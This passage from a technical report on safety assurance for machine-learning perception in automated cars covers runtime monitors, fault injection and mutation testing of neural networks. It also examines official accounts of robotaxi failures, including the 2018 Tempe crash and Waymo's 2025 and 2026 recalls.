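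Some false positives would not have caused ghost braking, because the team counted a box as false if it overlapped too little with the true outline, even when a person was inside it. Over all distances, 534 of the 990 false positives came from images of people, and the monitor removed only one of those. It removed all 456 that came from the cube and the pyramid, as it was designed to do. Whether that justifies the misses depends on how often a car meets such objects compared with how often it meets road workers.

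### Simulator runs and the limits of the safety case

The team also tested the whole system in motion. Starting positions, speeds, angles and figures could be combined into 2,430 scenarios with a pedestrian. The team chose 25 that together covered every pair of conditions. They added 13 scenarios with shapes instead of a pedestrian, and repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10%.

SMIRK braked for the pedestrian in all 25 original scenarios, as soon as the time to collision fell below four seconds, and never braked for a shape. The car still hit the pedestrian twice, but the detector did not cause either collision. In one case, a woman started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which left almost no time to slow down. In the other, the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before the impact.

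These runs did not expose the monitor's problem with the construction worker. He appeared in four of the 25 scenarios and in their four altered copies, and SMIRK braked every time. Even if we treat the eight runs as independent, eight successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 31%.

Borg and colleagues argue that their evidence is sufficient for SMIRK's narrow domain, but state that nobody should use it in a real vehicle. They had not worked out how the safety case would change for real vehicles. The simulator contains only what programmers add, so the network saw very few kinds of non-human object. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature, and all the non-human shapes shared a simpler one, so better radar modelling might have changed the results. The companies involved were reluctant to be named in anything that could suggest liability, and the team removed most of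 the record of who contributed what.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

SMIRK's monitor is an out-of-distribution detector, meaning that it looks for inputs unlike the training data. Engineers use such detectors in the hope that a network is right about familiar inputs and wrong about unfamiliar ones. The two questions can have different answers:

| | The network is right | The network is wrong |
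|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | The monitor correctly accepts it | The monitor lets the error through |
| **Unfamiliar input** | The monitor rejects a good answer, as with the construction worker | The monitor catches the error |

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, proposed judging monitors by the errors they catch. Their ideal monitor accepts an input when the network's answer is right and rejects it when the answer is wrong, however strange the input looks. This definition avoids having to decide what counts as unusual. One of their networks classified 93.7% of a set of small photographs correctly, 80.4% after they brightened the images somewhat, and 37.9% after they brightened them a lot, with no clear point at which the images became abnormal.

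By those figures, even a perfect out-of-distribution detector could be a poor monitor. The network would make 63 errors on 1,000 original photographs and 196 on 1,000 of the slightly brightened ones. A detector that rejected exactly the brightened images would catch 76% of all errors but also discard 804 correct answers.

Guérin and colleagues simulated such a perfect detector in 54 experiments, which combined three image datasets, two network designs and nine kinds of unusual input. The easiest case for the detector was unusual images of objects from classes the network had never learned, because every answer the network gave about them had to be wrong. Even then, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of errors, because the network also made mistakes on ordinary images. The detector caught a smaller share when the unusual images were blurred, brightened or adversarial.

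The choice of measure also affects which monitor looks best. The team compared six real monitors, including Outside-the-Box, which records the range of neuron outputs during training and rejects anything beyond it. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out at detecting unusual, or out-of-distribution, inputs. A carmaker that relied on published out-of-distribution scores could therefore buy the wrong monitor.

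They also found that fitting a monitor without the training examples that the network gets wrong can slightly improve it. Engineers usually fit a monitor to all the training data, and one network got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong. Leaving such images out raised the average share of errors that a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of its rejections that were justified.

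All these experiments used small pictures of single objects or digits, so the percentages do not apply to cars, but the distinction between unusual inputs and wrong predictions does. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set monitor thresholds, adopts this distinction and counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with landing aircraft by camera, also treats unusual inputs as at best a rough guide to errors. It adds that engineers can keep many existing out-of-distribution detectors if they judge each one by the errors it predicts.

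### FAME: checking outputs against a rule

A monitor can also check whether the network's output obeys a stated rule, regardless of how familiar the input is. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) presents a framework for this called FAME. Engineers write a safety requirement as a formula about how signals may change over time, and a tool turns it into a small program that checks the network's output as the car drives.

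The test rule required any object classified as a pedestrian to have a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of the images taken while it was within 30 metres ahead of the car. Checking this rule took less than 0.1% of the computing time that the detection network needed.

Yang and Wang tested a YOLOv4 detector with a runtime monitor in 200 simulated drives. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary drives. In 100 harder drives with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden people, the detector failed the safety requirement 31 times without any sign of trouble, and the monitor flagged 29 of these failures. In one of the failures, glare made the detector lose a nearby pedestrian for 12 images.

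With only 31 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 79% to 99%. More seriously, Yang and Wang logged a failure whenever the detector's output broke the same rule that the monitor checks, so a high detection rate was almost guaranteed. In one flagged case, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian and the detector's score dropped from 0.95 to 0.6 for three images. The detector still found the pedestrian throughout, and the example car's braking program would have kept the box because its threshold is 0.5. The 93.5% therefore doesn't measure the share of missed pedestrians that FAME would catch.

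The rule also applies only to objects that the network has classified as pedestrians. If the detector never reports a wheelchair user, there is no score to check. In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled the person as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a further rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled "statue". Engineers can check this in a simulator, which records what each object is, but a car on the road has no such record.

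The absence of false alarms in ordinary drives is encouraging, but Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, a car making ten such drives a day would have a false alarm about every three days, which is too many if each one triggers an emergency stop. They don't report how many false alarms occurred in the harder drives, where rain and glare make them more likely. The experiment also counted warnings without measuring whether they would prevent collisions.

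Yang and Wang argue that a carmaker could pair a network responsible for an ASIL D function with a simpler monitor developed to ASIL B. ISO 26262 allows engineers to divide a requirement this way only if the two parts are sufficiently independent. A monitor that reads only the network's output is not independent of it when the network fails to report a person.

A monitor needs information from another source to catch that failure. SMIRK's radar already provides it, because it reports objects on a collision course whether or not the camera network recognises them. As designed, SMIRK does nothing if the network finds no pedestrian. It could instead slow the car gently whenever the radar reports such an object but the network finds no pedestrian. This would give the driver more time, but the car would sometimes slow unnecessarily for cones and boxes.

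## Faults put in on purpose: fault injection and mutation testing

Engineers can check whether a backup, a monitor or a test set works by putting faults into the system themselves, because real failures are too rare to wait for. In fault injection, they corrupt values while the software runs and see whether the car stays safe. In mutation testing, they make many slightly faulty copies of a program and count how many the tests detect. Both methods come from conventional software engineering, and researchers have applied both to neural networks.

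### Corrupting values in Apollo and Nvidia's software

Salay and colleagues judged that engineers could use fault injection on ML components without changing the technique, and tools for driving software soon followed. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes two early ones. AVFI imitates hardware errors by altering software, and Kayotee can also flip bits directly in a car's processors. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Jha, Banerjee and colleagues looked for the faults that would do the most harm, testing Apollo 3.0 and Nvidia's DriveAV in simulators.

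The team injected faults at two levels. In the graphics processor, they flipped one or two bits in the result of an instruction. They did not inject faults into memory or caches because error-correcting codes protect those. In the driving software, they overwrote the output of a module, such as the distance to an obstacle, the obstacle's class, or the throttle command. They set values with fixed limits to the maximum or minimum, and doubled or halved values such as speed, since the software might have detected a larger change. This gave 41 types of software fault.

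In 2,400 random fault-injection experiments on the graphics processor running Nvidia's software, 1.9% of the faults silently changed a driving command, but none made the car unsafe. Another 7.35% made the software crash or freeze, which the researchers expected a backup system to handle. Over several weeks, about 5,000 random injections produced no hazards.

Jha and colleagues give three reasons why a brief error may cause no harm. The software recalculates its results many times a second, so a single wrong value soon disappears. It also combines several sensors and tracks objects over time, which hides a brief error in one sensor. Finally, the car has enough room to recover at most moments in a drive.

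### Choosing faults with a causal model

To find the exceptions, the team needed to measure how close the car was to danger. They used

δ = *d*(safe) − *d*(stop),

where *d*(safe) is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and *d*(stop) is how far it needs to stop. A fault is critical if δ is positive without the fault and zero or negative with it. In one example, a car was travelling at 33.5 metres per second when another car moved into its lane, and δ fell from 20 metres to 2. Raising the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment caused a crash.

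The team predicted which faults would be critical with a Bayesian network, a model in which arrows show which variables influence which others and probabilities describe how strongly. They took the arrows from the structure of the driving software and estimated the probabilities from simulated drives, some with random faults. The search then had four steps:

1. Record every variable during a drive without faults.
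2. At each moment, set one variable in the model to a corrupted value and remove the arrows that lead into it.
3. Predict the car's most likely speed, position and direction one step later.
4. Calculate the new stopping distance and check whether δ is still positive.

Removing the arrows makes this a causal model. In ordinary driving, a high throttle command usually coincides with an empty road, because the planner accelerates when the way is clear. A model based only on past moments with a high throttle might therefore predict that a high throttle is safe. Without the arrows, the model treats the high throttle as imposed on the car, regardless of the road conditions.

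The team applied this method only to Apollo, in three simulated drives of 2,400 scenes each. With 41 fault types, one drive has 98,400 possible faults. Simulating them all at nine minutes each would take 615 days. The model selected 561 critical faults from the three drives in less than four hours. In simulation, 460 of these (82%) led to a hazard, which the team defined as the car leaving its lane or coming within one metre of the nearest object in its path. Accidents involving a pedestrian made up 95% of the hazards. The study claims a 3,690-fold speed-up, but this excludes the roughly 54 hours of simulation used to confirm the results.

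The 460 hazards came from 68 of the 7,200 scenes, typically when Apollo first registered a pedestrian or began to brake. Scenes like these are useful for testing a monitor because reacting too slowly matters most in them. Faults in the throttle command made up 24% of the critical faults, and faults in the obstacle class after Apollo had combined its sensor data made up 15%. None of the faults selected with the model corrupted the camera's own classification.

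However, the 561 faults do not indicate how often a real hardware error would endanger the car. The team wrote the wrong values directly into the outputs of software modules, and their experiments on the graphics processor suggest that few hardware errors reach those outputs.

The study also offers some evidence that redundancy helps. Nvidia's software coped better than Apollo when the team removed obstacles from each system's results. Jha and colleagues attribute this partly to a separate network that looks for drivable space, so the car can still avoid an object that its detector has lost. But Nvidia's software drove on motorways and Apollo in towns, so the difference may be partly due to the roads.

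### Corrupted values and wrong learning

Fault injection tests whether a system tolerates values that differ from the ones it would normally compute, using a run without injected faults as the reference. If a detector has learned to ignore wheelchair users, it also ignores them in the reference run. A simulation would reveal the problem only if it included a wheelchair user in the road, and it would then do so before anyone injected a fault.

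The critical faults in Apollo also lasted for just one scene, whereas a detector that has learned the wrong thing may miss a person for as long as that person is in view. Engineers can imitate this longer failure by deleting a pedestrian from the detector's output for 28 images in a row and checking whether the radar or another part of the car responds. This tests how well the rest of the car copes with a missed pedestrian, but engineers still need other methods to find out which pedestrians the detector misses.

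### Making mutants of a network

Mutation testing checks the tests themselves. In the hand-written braking program, a tool might create an altered copy, called a mutant, by changing "brake if the time to collision is less than 1.0 seconds" to "less than or equal to 1.0 seconds". A test at exactly 1.0 seconds gives different results for the two versions, so it detects, or "kills", the mutant. If the testers try only 0.8 and 2.0 seconds, the mutant survives, and they know which test to add. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

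Mutation testing is worthwhile only if tests that kill mutants also find real bugs. For conventional software they generally do, according to research summarised in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025). That research includes studies of Java programs and of production code at Google.

A network's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, so researchers had to invent new kinds of mutant. *DeepMutation* (2018) proposed two. Pre-training mutants come from altering the training data or the training program and then training a new network. Post-training mutants come from altering a trained network, for example by shuffling a neuron's weights, blocking the neuron's output or removing a layer. The paper left open how closely either kind resembles the faults people introduce.

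DeepCrime, a later tool, makes only pre-training mutants. Its developers based its operators, the rules for making mutants, on studies of real faults, including the taxonomy by Humbatova and colleagues. They proposed 35 operators and implemented 24, according to *DeepMetis* (2021).

| What the operators change | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 5 | Give some examples the wrong label |
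| Training settings | 4 | Lower the learning rate |
| Activation functions, which turn a neuron's sum into its output | 3 | Replace one function with another |
| Regularisation and early stopping, which limit how closely a network fits its examples | 5 | Switch off a different share of neurons during training |
| Weights | 3 | Start training from different values |
| Loss function | 1 | Score the network's errors in another way |
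| Optimiser, which adjusts the weights | 2 | Use a different optimiser |
| Validation | 1 | Remove the data used to check progress |

### Detecting a mutant despite chance

One test can kill a mutant of the braking program, because the program always gives the same answer to the same input. Networks trained from the same code differ from one another by chance, so one wrong answer is weak evidence that a mutation caused it. In an extreme example from *MuFF*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) trained two networks from the same code to recognise handwritten digits and applied the same post-training mutation operator to both. The accuracy of the two mutants differed by almost 63 percentage points. When the researchers applied the operator twice to a single network, the two resulting mutants still differed by 44 points.

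DeepCrime therefore compares groups of networks. By default, it trains the original program 20 times and each mutated program 20 times. A test set kills a mutant if the two groups' accuracy on it differs by more than chance would explain and by enough to matter. According to *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025), the default requirements are a *p*-value below 0.05 and a non-negligible effect size (the difference relative to the spread of the results).

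Some mutants behave so much like the original that no test could reasonably kill them. DeepCrime deals with this by checking each mutant on the training data, where its behaviour should differ most. The mutation score for one operator is

score = |*K*(test) ∩ *K*(train)| ÷ |*K*(train)|,

where *K*(test) and *K*(train) are the settings of the operator whose mutants the test set and the training set kill. Suppose testers apply the wrong-label operator to a network that classifies pedestrians:

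| Share of labels changed | Does the training set kill the mutant? | Does the test set kill it? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No | No |
| 10% | Yes | No |
| 20% | Yes | Yes |
| 40% | Yes | Yes |
| 60% | Yes | Yes |

The first mutant doesn't count, so the score is 3/4 = 0.75. If the same test set scores 0.20 for removing training data and 1.00 for changing the loss function, its overall score is the average of the three, 0.65. Testers can see from the 0.20 that the test set is weak at detecting removed training data.

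Other tools calculate the score differently, which can change the result greatly. *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four images of digits (3, 5, 3 and 7) and two mutants. One mutant gets the first two images wrong, and the other gets all four wrong. If a single wrong answer kills a mutant, the score is 1. *DeepMutation* instead counts how many of the ten digit classes the tests kill in each mutant. That is two for the first mutant and three for the second, so the score is (2 + 3)/20 = 0.25.

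A test set's mutation score doesn't directly estimate the share of faults it finds. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues examined seven image-recognition networks and found that the relation between the two varied widely across networks and was often far from linear. When they fitted a separate formula for each network using its training data, the predicted shares agreed closely with the actual ones (*R*² of at least 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit), with a typical error of about 9 percentage points. They used post-training mutants, so mutants may be useful for comparing test sets even if they don't closely resemble developers' mistakes.

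### Comparing mutants with real faults

Mutants' resemblance to real faults matters more when researchers use them as substitutes, for example to test whether a repair tool works. Ahmed and colleagues measured this resemblance for 86 faults from four public collections. The 19 faults from CleanML are in the training data, such as missing values, duplicates and inconsistent entries. The other 67, from DeepFD, DeepLocalize and defect4ML, are in training programs.

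For each fault, the team had a faulty version and a fixed version. They made mutants of the fixed version with DeepCrime and with DeepMutation++, which mutates models after training. They ran DeepMutation++ both with its default settings and with a range of settings that changed up to 100% of the weights or neurons. To limit computation, they trained and evaluated each model five times, fewer than DeepCrime's default of 20.

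The comparison starts with individual test inputs. An input exposes a mutant in one run if the fixed model gets it right and the mutant gets it wrong. The killing probability *KP* is the share of the five runs in which this happens, and the team calculated it for the real fault in the same way. They then used two measures:

coupling strength = Σ min(*KP*(mutant), *KP*(fault)) ÷ Σ *KP*(mutant)

overlap = Σ min(*KP*(mutant), *KP*(fault)) ÷ Σ max(*KP*(mutant), *KP*(fault))

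Each sum runs over all test inputs. Coupling strength measures how far the inputs that expose the mutant also expose the real fault. Overlap also penalises a mutant for failing to react to inputs that expose the fault. An invented example with four images shows the difference:

| Image | *KP* of mutant | *KP* of real fault | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult at dusk | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
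| Child at dusk | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Adult behind a van | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Wheelchair user | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| **Sum** | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 3.0 |

Coupling strength is 1.4/2.0 = 0.70, and overlap is 1.4/3.0 = 0.47. The mutant always recognises the wheelchair user, whom the faulty model always misses. Adding a hundred more wheelchair users to the test set would leave coupling strength at 0.70 but reduce overlap almost to zero.

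The table below gives the number of faults for which pre-training mutants had the highest median value:

| Collection | Faults | Highest coupling strength | Highest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanML | 19 | 15 (79%) | 14 (74%) |
| DeepFD | 25 | 15 (60%) | 20 (80%) |
| DeepLocalize | 18 | 8 (44%) | 13 (72%) |
| defect4ML | 24 | 18 (75%) | 17 (71%) |
| **All** | 86 | 56 (65%) | 64 (74%) |

These counts slightly favour the pre-training mutants, because the team counted ties as wins for them. A statistical test on the paired medians also favoured the pre-training mutants, with *p* below 0.001 in every comparison between the two approaches. The team reported the size of the advantage on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that neither approach is ahead. For coupling strength, it was 0.76 against the default post-training mutants and 0.47 against those with the wider range of settings; for overlap,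 it was 0.85 and 0.62. The advantage also held across most individual operators, so it was not due to just a few good ones.

Pre-training mutants resemble real faults more closely than post-training mutants do, but the resemblance is still weak. The median overlap for individual DeepCrime operators was only about 0.15 to 0.25, against less than 0.20 for the post-training operators, so a typical pre-training mutant fails on a rather different set of inputs from the real fault. Results were worst for the data faults in CleanML, where overlap stayed below 0.4 for every approach. This is discouraging for work on pedestrian detectors, where wrong labels and missing examples are among the main concerns.

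Some of the low values reflect the test data more than the mutants. In one DeepFD case with only 20 training examples, all the pre-training mutants reached perfect accuracy, so no input could expose them. Ahmed and colleagues recommend checking for such cases first and using other measures alongside accuracy, such as the network's confidence. All 86 faults involved classification, mostly of small images or tables of data, rather than finding objects in a scene.

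### How real the real faults are

Any study of realism depends on its collection of real faults. Jahangirova and colleagues checked five benchmarks against the original reports. In three of these benchmarks, the faults they analysed that met all their conditions for realism numbered only 2 of 36 in DeepFD, 11 of 38 in DeepLocalize and 29 of 68 in defect4ML.

In some DeepFD cases, the benchmark's makers removed 20% of the training data from the faulty version and restored it in the fixed one, although the original report mentioned no such problem. DeepCrime also has a mutation operator that removes training data. If changes like this remain in the 67 program faults that Ahmed and colleagues used, they may make DeepCrime's mutants look more realistic than they are. Jahangirova and colleagues say that building a benchmark by filling gaps in a forum post is not very different from mutating a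 program by hand.

Many of the faults are also hard to reproduce. Jahangirova and colleagues selected 90 that met their conditions, though they waived the conditions on training data for faults in array shapes. They ran the faulty and fixed versions 20 times each. They counted a fault that lowered performance as reproduced only if the fixed version's worst run was at least as good as the faulty version's best and the improvement was statistically significant. They reproduced 49 of the 90 (54%); Ahmed and colleagues cite 52%, from an earlier version of the work. Of the 41 faults they could not reproduce, 19 failed because of outdated software. In nine others, all from defect4ML, the supposed fix made no significant difference.

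Only three of the 49 faults behaved inconsistently across the 20 runs, so a fault that can be reproduced is usually stable. Faults in raw reports are reproducible far less often than those in curated collections. Ahmed and colleagues cite a study by Morovati and colleagues in which only about 3% of the deep-learning faults reported on GitHub and Stack Overflow were reproducible. The shortage of reproducible real faults is the main reason for using mutants despite their weaknesses.

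### The price of retraining

The more realistic mutants, such as DeepCrime's, take much longer to generate and analyze. Kim and colleagues report that their MuFF tool, which weakens weights or neurons after training, generated mutants 61 times faster than DeepCrime. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues timed the whole analysis for one small digit-recognition network. It took less than 49 minutes with DeepMutation++ and more than 123 hours with DeepCrime, about 150 times as long. That was a single experiment, so the ratio could be quite different for a large detector.

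Suppose a pedestrian detector takes one day to train. If all 24 DeepCrime operators applied to it, trying each at five settings and training each mutant 20 times would take 2,400 days of computing. A carmaker could spread this over a hundred machines and finish in 24 days, but would have to repeat the work for each new version of the detector. Testers are more likely to choose a few operators that match the faults they worry about.

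Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026), in *TensorMutation*, tried to avoid the retraining. They collected 25,252 pairs of original models and DeepCrime mutants, held out some models for testing, and used others to train a network that predicts how a mutation would change a model's weights. This network can then alter a new model directly. On 12 real faults, the predicted mutants had the highest median similarity to the fault and were significantly better than those from DeepMutation++. But they were not significantly better than random changes of the same overall size, so the experiment did not establish that the learned predictions made mutants more realistic. It also covered only multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler than the networks used to detect pedestrians.

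### Automotive failures without an operator

Jahangirova and colleagues found that DeepCrime's operators could reproduce only 62 of 305 benchmark faults (20%), even when combined. The share rises to 43% without two benchmarks that hardly suit the tool. One contains only array-shape faults, and the other's programs do not use Keras, the framework DeepCrime supports. About 38% of real faults also involved more than one change, whereas DeepCrime makes one change at a time.

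Neither DeepCrime nor DeepMutation++ was designed for cars. Judging by the descriptions of their operators, they leave out several failures that matter for a pedestrian detector:

| Failure | Nearest operator | What the operator leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators leave wheelchair users unmarked | Change some training labels | Errors concentrated in one kind of pedestrian |
| No training images show half-hidden people at dusk | Remove some training data, or thin out rare classes | Gaps within a class that depend on the conditions |
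| Training boxes are in the wrong place | Change some training labels | The position and size of a box |
| The car gets a new model of camera | Add noise to training data | A change that happens after training |
| The car's code swaps the red and blue channels | None | A mismatch between training and use |
| The detector misses one person in 28 images in a row | None | Errors that persist over time |

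A carmaker could write some of the missing operators itself. To imitate a gap in the data, it could remove every training image that shows a wheelchair user, retrain the detector 20 times and check whether the results on its test set change. It would need a record of which images show wheelchair users. The original detector must also be able to detect wheelchair users, or the retrained ones will behave no differently.

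The result would depend on whether the testers report wheelchair users separately, because ten wheelchair users among 10,000 pedestrians barely affect the overall miss rate. If the original detector finds nine of the ten and the mutant finds two, the overall rate rises by only 0.07 percentage points. If chance differences between training runs have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, comparing 20 runs of each gives a *p*-value of about 0.28, so the mutant survives. The miss rate for wheelchair users alone rises from 10% to 80%, and comparing that rate would almost certainly kill the mutant with the same ten images.

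## Robotaxi failures on the road, 2018 to 2026

Official accounts of failures on public roads are a useful check on the techniques because they include some mistakes that nobody anticipated, which injected faults and mutants can't imitate. The most detailed accounts concern robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver, and the test cars that preceded them. A company that finds a safety defect in the United States must file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For driving software, the remedy is usually an update. The company writes the report itself and rarely identifies the component that failed, so any attribution to machine learning is tentative.

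### The death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had fitted with its own driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the system's data. The system reported no sensor failures, and its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 71 km/h.

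| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
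| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane, fully in its way |

The software predicted where an object would go from its past positions and from a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. It treated anything in the class "other" as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its past positions, so it kept losing the evidence that a woman was moving across the road.

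ATG's design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software assigned these pedestrians no goal, though it could still use their speed to predict that they would cross if it consistently classified them as pedestrians. It never classified this woman as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to the same design omission.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. ATG had added this delay to guard against false alarms, giving the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. But the car did not alert the operator when the delay began, and she had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before impact. After the delay, the software could not avoid the crash within its braking limits, and ATG had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less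 severe. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h.

Removing the delay would not have prevented the crash. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from her when the emergency began. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s², but it also limited how quickly braking could increase, so reaching that rate took 1.4 seconds. Even if braking had started at once, the car would have hit her at roughly 50 km/h or more. ATG later allowed braking to build up four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 36 km/h. To avoid the crash within these limits, the software would have had to predict her path earlier.

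### Classification and logic in the Tempe crash

The NTSB does not say whether a trained network classified the woman. One would expect a trained classifier to change its labels for an unusual object, and a person pushing a bicycle is hard to classify for a system with separate classes for pedestrians and cyclists. But the rules that discarded her past positions, ignored crossings away from a crosswalk and delayed the brakes look like ordinary design decisions. Even with the same unstable labels, the software might have predicted her path if it had kept her past positions.

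Conventional techniques could have exposed much of this. With fault injection, engineers could have taken a recording of someone crossing a road, overwritten the object's class every half second and checked whether the predicted path still crossed the road. They would not have needed to know why a classifier might change its output. A hazard analysis could have listed people crossing away from crosswalks, since ATG already knew about them. Its operators were trained for such crossings and told investigators that they encountered them routinely, but the company had not required its software to handle them.

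ATG's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash, but those drives did not reveal the problem. The company had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, but in 33 of them another vehicle struck the test car.

The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians but was deactivated whenever ATG's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes weren't designed to prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

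After the crash, ATG kept Volvo's system on and removed the braking delay. It also changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed, and to include crossing outside a crosswalk among pedestrians' possible goals. ATG then simulated the crash with software from September 2018. It reported that the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Because the software had changed in several ways, the simulation does not show which change mattered most. ATG reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, but it was then testing at no more than 40 km/h.

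### Waymo's freeway construction zones

In June 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, recalled 3,871 cars because they might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. Its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 events. Six took place in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones. The other seven happened on May 18 in the San Francisco Bay Area, where cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

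A passenger told a local station about one such ride in May, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. He said the car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights, and that police chased it.

Waymo attributed the failure to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. Failing to recognise the zone suggests a fault in perception, which is usually learned, while wrong priorities suggest a fault in planning, which may rely on written rules, training or both. Waymo left the form's separate field for the cause blank. The remedy does not show whether perception, planning or both failed, because the update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

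If the cars failed to recognise the construction zones, counting test scenes by type of closure might have shown that the tests included too few closed ramps or rows of cones. If the cars' priorities were wrong, a metamorphic test could have added another hazard beside a closed lane and checked that the car still stayed out of the lane. The Phoenix closures were planned, so a simpler check could have compared the car's route with a list of closed roads, regardless of what the cameras detected. Waymo's remedy included operational changes to better identify planned construction zones.

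Waymo's cars began returning to freeways on June 25, and the whole driverless fleet had the new software by June 29. But the problem recurred. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. None caused a collision or injury. The last three happened even though Waymo had tightened its operating limits on November 6, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong.

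California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways across the country. On November 19, Waymo filed another recall, covering 4,488 cars. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on a remedy.

The June update did not eliminate the failure, but it may have made it less frequent. The 13 events in the June filing span 38 days and the 11 later ones span 40, but neither account gives the distance the cars drove on freeways. Waymo also restricted freeway driving during part of the first period. According to the June filing, the company acted on "these and other events", so 13 may not be the full count.

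### Why the filings put the defect in every car

Waymo estimated that all 3,871 cars had the defect. If each of the 13 events involved a different car, only about 0.3% of the fleet drove into a construction zone.

The estimated share of recalled cars with the defect is 100% because they all run the same driving software. A recall for a mechanical part may cover 5,000 cars when only 100 have a badly soldered heater, which would make the estimate 2%. A software defect is in every copy, so any car may fail under the conditions that trigger it. In ISO 26262 terms, this is a systematic failure, not a random hardware failure. The shared software also explains how seven cars could make similar mistakes on the same day.

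### School buses, floods and a police officer's signal

Shared software can also spread a new fault through a fleet within weeks. In late 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 cars because some stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release of August 20. The software already had features to keep the car from obstructing buses. The release changed how it predicted what other road users would do, so it sometimes treated the waiting car as being in the bus's way and moved off. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

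The filing does not specify whether the new prediction method used machine learning, though prediction often does, as in Apollo. Testing the parts separately could have missed the problem, because the older features had not caused it and the new predictions might have been better on average. A stronger check is to replay recorded encounters with school buses through the old and new releases and review every case where only the new one drives on. Waymo may have run such a test, but the filing describes only the validation of the later repair.

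NHTSA is now investigating the repair. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that most of the incidents under examination occurred after the remedy date. Cars kept passing stopped buses after the update, but this does not show that the update made matters worse, since the period after it was much longer.

The flooded-road recall of 2026 points more clearly to a fault in the car's response. On April 20, an empty Waymo car detected water that might be too deep to cross on a road with a 64 km/h speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it slowed down but did not stop. Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* places the event in San Antonio. A learned component may still have misjudged the depth, but better detection alone would not help if the software responds to possibly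 deep water by continuing slowly. An analyst who traced each detection to the car's response could have found this on paper, as in the C-FMEA example of a car that classifies a cow correctly but ignores it. As an immediate remedy, Waymo restricted driving by the 3,791 recalled cars at times and places with a higher risk of floods.

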